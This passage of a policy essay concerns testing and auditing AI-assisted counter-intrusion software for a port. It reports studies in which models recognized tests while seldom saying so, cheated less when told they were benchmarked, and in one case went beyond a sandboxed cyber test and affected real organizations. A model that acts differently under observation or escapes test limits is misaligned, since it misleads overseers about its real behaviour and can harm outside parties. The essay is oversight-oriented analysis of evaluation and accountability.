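Replaying past incidents is an easy way to test that part. The tester gives the software the log of a real intrusion up to some moment and notes what it would do next. This works for only one step, because the rest of the log reflects how the attacker reacted to what people actually did. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did much the same with OpenAI's chat models, using about 1.3 million real conversations. They cut each conversation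 off at a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates after release. But for one misbehavior, in which the model acted as if it had searched the web when it had only used the browser as a calculator, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2.

Replay also misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million cases has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed cases. A port has far fewer serious intrusions to replay than OpenAI has conversations, so it would need other victims' logs. There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile. OpenAI reports that improving a model on tests built from its own past failures led to safer behavior in real use.

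A practice network lets the test continue past the first step. The tester builds a copy of the port and a fake server in B, with a pretend broadcaster and pretend firms, and has people attack it. The network has to be sealed off from the outside. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before resuming most of its work: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. Testing counter-intrusion is even riskier,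 because the software is supposed to break into outside machines.

A sealed network needs convincing imitations of the outside world. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the answers software tools would have given, then asked another model to pick the real record from a pair. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitator could consult the original session, the code, past answers and read-only network services.

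Testers can also plant evidence. In some runs the attacker should work for a gang or a third country but leave a false trail, such as tools that B's intelligence service normally uses. In others the server should also host a clinic's systems, which the software will find only if it checks a second source. A run counts as a violation if the software blames the wrong party or proposes an action that would interrupt a bystander. Some runs need accurate trails and servers with no bystanders, because software that never proposes anything would pass all the others.

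### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the software completes 300 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs, the highest rate p that the result leaves open comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single violation among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

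Even at a 1% violation rate, 1,000 ports running this software could commit 120 violations a year if each reached the policy's annual limit of 12 foreign entries.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble real attacks. Testers who have only 30 incidents might make ten versions of each to get 300 runs. If the variations don't affect how the software responds, only 30 of the runs are independent, and the limit is 9.5%.

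Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem. Suppose one false trail in 1,000 fools the software, which gives a violation rate of 0.1% in random testing. An attacker who obtains a copy and tries 1,000 different trails has a 63% chance of finding one that works. He can then reuse it against every port with the same software and succeed almost every time. The 3,000 clean runs still put an upper limit on the estimated rate of accidental errors. For deliberate deception, a more useful measure would be the number of days a skilled team with full access to the software needs to make the software commit its first violation.

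### Software that suspects a test

Recent language models often work out that they are in a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations, relying mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching their US counterparts within a few months.

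A model can recognize a test without saying so, and even if it does say so, its behavior may not change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, concludes that no single measure captures recognition, disclosure and behavior. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. An auditor who searched its replies for signs of suspicion would miss nearly all the cases in which it recognized a test.

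The evidence on whether models act on their suspicions of being tested is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

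In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's sentence contained a hint about what the benchmark measured.

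Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives almost no indication of whether this awareness improved or worsened behavior, or by how much.

This weakens the evidence from clean runs. Suppose the port's model recognizes 80% of the 300 runs as tests and behaves well in those runs only for that reason. Then only 60 runs are evidence about real use, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%. If it recognizes 99% of them, three runs count and the limit is 63%. If the port's model behaved like the ones Hsu and Arnesen studied, the tests would exaggerate the danger instead. The tester usually doesn't know which case applies.

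More realistic tests help up to a point. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated a coding assistant so closely that models could barely tell its ordinary tasks from real use. When asked, though, the models could still pick out tasks that offered a chance to sabotage research. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes another method, in which testers replay a real session and add the test only at the end. A port's automated defender would be hard to fool with either method, because an opportunity to enter a foreign server looks like a trap. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews, reports that experts disagree about the value of such planted opportunities as evidence.

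Suspicion could also cause harm in real use if a model mistook the real server in B for part of a test and gave less weight to the people who depend on it. This is another reason to put fixed code, which makes no such judgment, between the model and any foreign machine.

### Comparing the forecast with the damage

American forces estimate a strike's collateral damage beforehand and assess its results afterwards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers the estimate and a list of places that forces should not strike. Their *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019), an edition now out of date, covers the assessment. Analysts examine the damage to the target, the damage to everything else, and whether the weapon worked as expected, and may then recommend another attack.

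Cyber damage, unlike most bomb damage, can't be seen from the air. Chojnacki and Harrell, in *Assessing Non-Kinetic Effects in Support of Military Operations*, note that non-physical effects can take days, weeks or months to appear, and that analysts must infer them from indirect signs, often under pressure to judge too early. The 2019 methodology sorted temporary cyber effects into five kinds: denied, disrupted, degraded, deceived and manipulated. These labels describe what happened to the target but not how much harm it caused, so a broadcaster and a spam server that both went offline for an hour could get the same label.

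The port can see even less of the damage it causes than an army can. Its software can detect that the intruder's traffic stopped, and staff can check from outside whether the broadcaster's site loads, but neither can detect a parcel firm's missing orders. If the port went back into the server to look, B might resent that as much as the first entry. B and the hosting company can see more, but B has reason to inflate the losses, and the company may not want to admit that it had an intruder.

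If the software counts damage it can't detect as zero, it will underestimate the harm it has caused and may calculate that another strike is needed. A safer rule would be to assume at least the forecast harm until somebody in B reports otherwise.

Even a visible effect can have several causes. Chojnacki and Harrell recommend analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed for the CIA. Analysts list every plausible explanation, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favor.

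In the port case, the intruder may have stopped because of the freeze, because he had finished, or because staff closed his way in. The recovery of the cargo system fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. Traffic that stopped within two seconds of the freeze is hard to explain if he left because he had finished. The analysts then report which explanations they rejected and why, as the sample record does for attribution. Chojnacki and Harrell have applied the method to effects in past wars, where they already knew the outcome, so its value during a live operation is unproven.

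Over time these comparisons would give the port a correction factor. In the sample record, the real cost in money was 1.6 times the forecast. If that were typical, a defender with a response factor of 0.5 would be returning 0.8 of the harm it suffered, and it would need a factor of about 0.31 to return half. The correction would take years to become reliable because the policy allows so few entries. Williams and colleagues fixed their main forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and the port should do the same.

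### Choosing an auditor

| Auditor | Access to secret evidence | Independence from the port | When it can act | Whether B might believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyers | Full | Low | Before and after | No |
| A's courts | Whatever a judge can order | High | Mostly after, if someone sues | Unlikely |
| Parliamentary committee | Depends on the law and on ministers | Mixed | After | Unlikely |
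| Independent expert body | Full, if the law grants it | High, if the government can't dismiss its members | Before and after | Perhaps |
| Third country | Only what A shares | High | After | More likely |

In-house lawyers are the most likely to be available within the two hours the policy allows, and they can stop an operation before it does harm. But the port pays them, and they may have helped write the rules they are checking. Courts are independent, but few victims in B would sue, as with hack-back. Secrecy can also limit what judges see. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to give the ICJ its naval orders, and the court declined to infer anything from the refusal beyond what the events showed. A parliamentary committee can question ministers and change the law, though few of its members could evaluate an attribution from raw logs.

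An independent body like Japan's commission could employ people who can. Its usefulness depends on access, which the people under audit often control. When Souly and colleagues tested models from two companies, they could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A should therefore guarantee the body access by law. The best arrangement is probably for in-house lawyers to review each operation beforehand, and for an independent body to review every record afterwards and report to a committee.

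An audit by a third country has the best chance of persuading B, but A would have to trust that country with intelligence. Even then, B may reject the result. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010, South Korea invited foreign experts to help investigate, including some from Sweden, which was not a military ally. The investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied responsibility and asked to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused.

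### Whether B could be convinced

B has good reasons to doubt any audit that A arranges. A could show the auditor one program and run another. It could also leave out the operations it would rather hide, and inspecting the records it hands over can't rule that out. The evidence that would matter most to B is how A identified B's intelligence service, and B could use that to avoid being caught next time. In the port case, A would lose a year of work on one intruder if it disclosed everything.

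B can check some of A's account on its own. Suppose A tells B that it froze one program on a server from 09:07 to 10:07 and touched nothing else. B can examine the server to check this. If several such notices prove accurate, B has some reason to believe the next one, though it still can't tell whether A has left other entries unreported. Accurate notices would persuade B that A did what it said it did, but not that A was right to blame B's intelligence service.

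Besides the rules themselves, A could publish a good deal without exposing its methods:

- the fixed code that runs the checks, with the dollar figures removed
- the number of test runs, the kinds of scenario and every violation
- yearly totals of foreign entries and of refused proposals, with the reason for each refusal
- the average ratio of observed to forecast harm
- who audited the records and what they were not allowed to see

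Yearly totals could expose a covert operation if A made only one entry that year, so A might have to publish them late or combine several years. Releasing the language model itself would be a mistake, because attackers could use it to find false trails that work. Outsiders can still run useful tests with public material. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with a public collection, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used the private ones.

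A could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each record as soon as the staff complete it. A fingerprint is a short code that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if the file is altered. It reveals nothing about the contents, provided the file includes some random text to prevent guessing. If B complains years later, A can show the record to a third country, which can check that it matches the fingerprint and so hasn't been changed since. A would have to number the fingerprints in one public series. Otherwise it could publish fingerprints of several versions of a record and later produce whichever version suited it. The fingerprint can't show that the staff wrote the record honestly.
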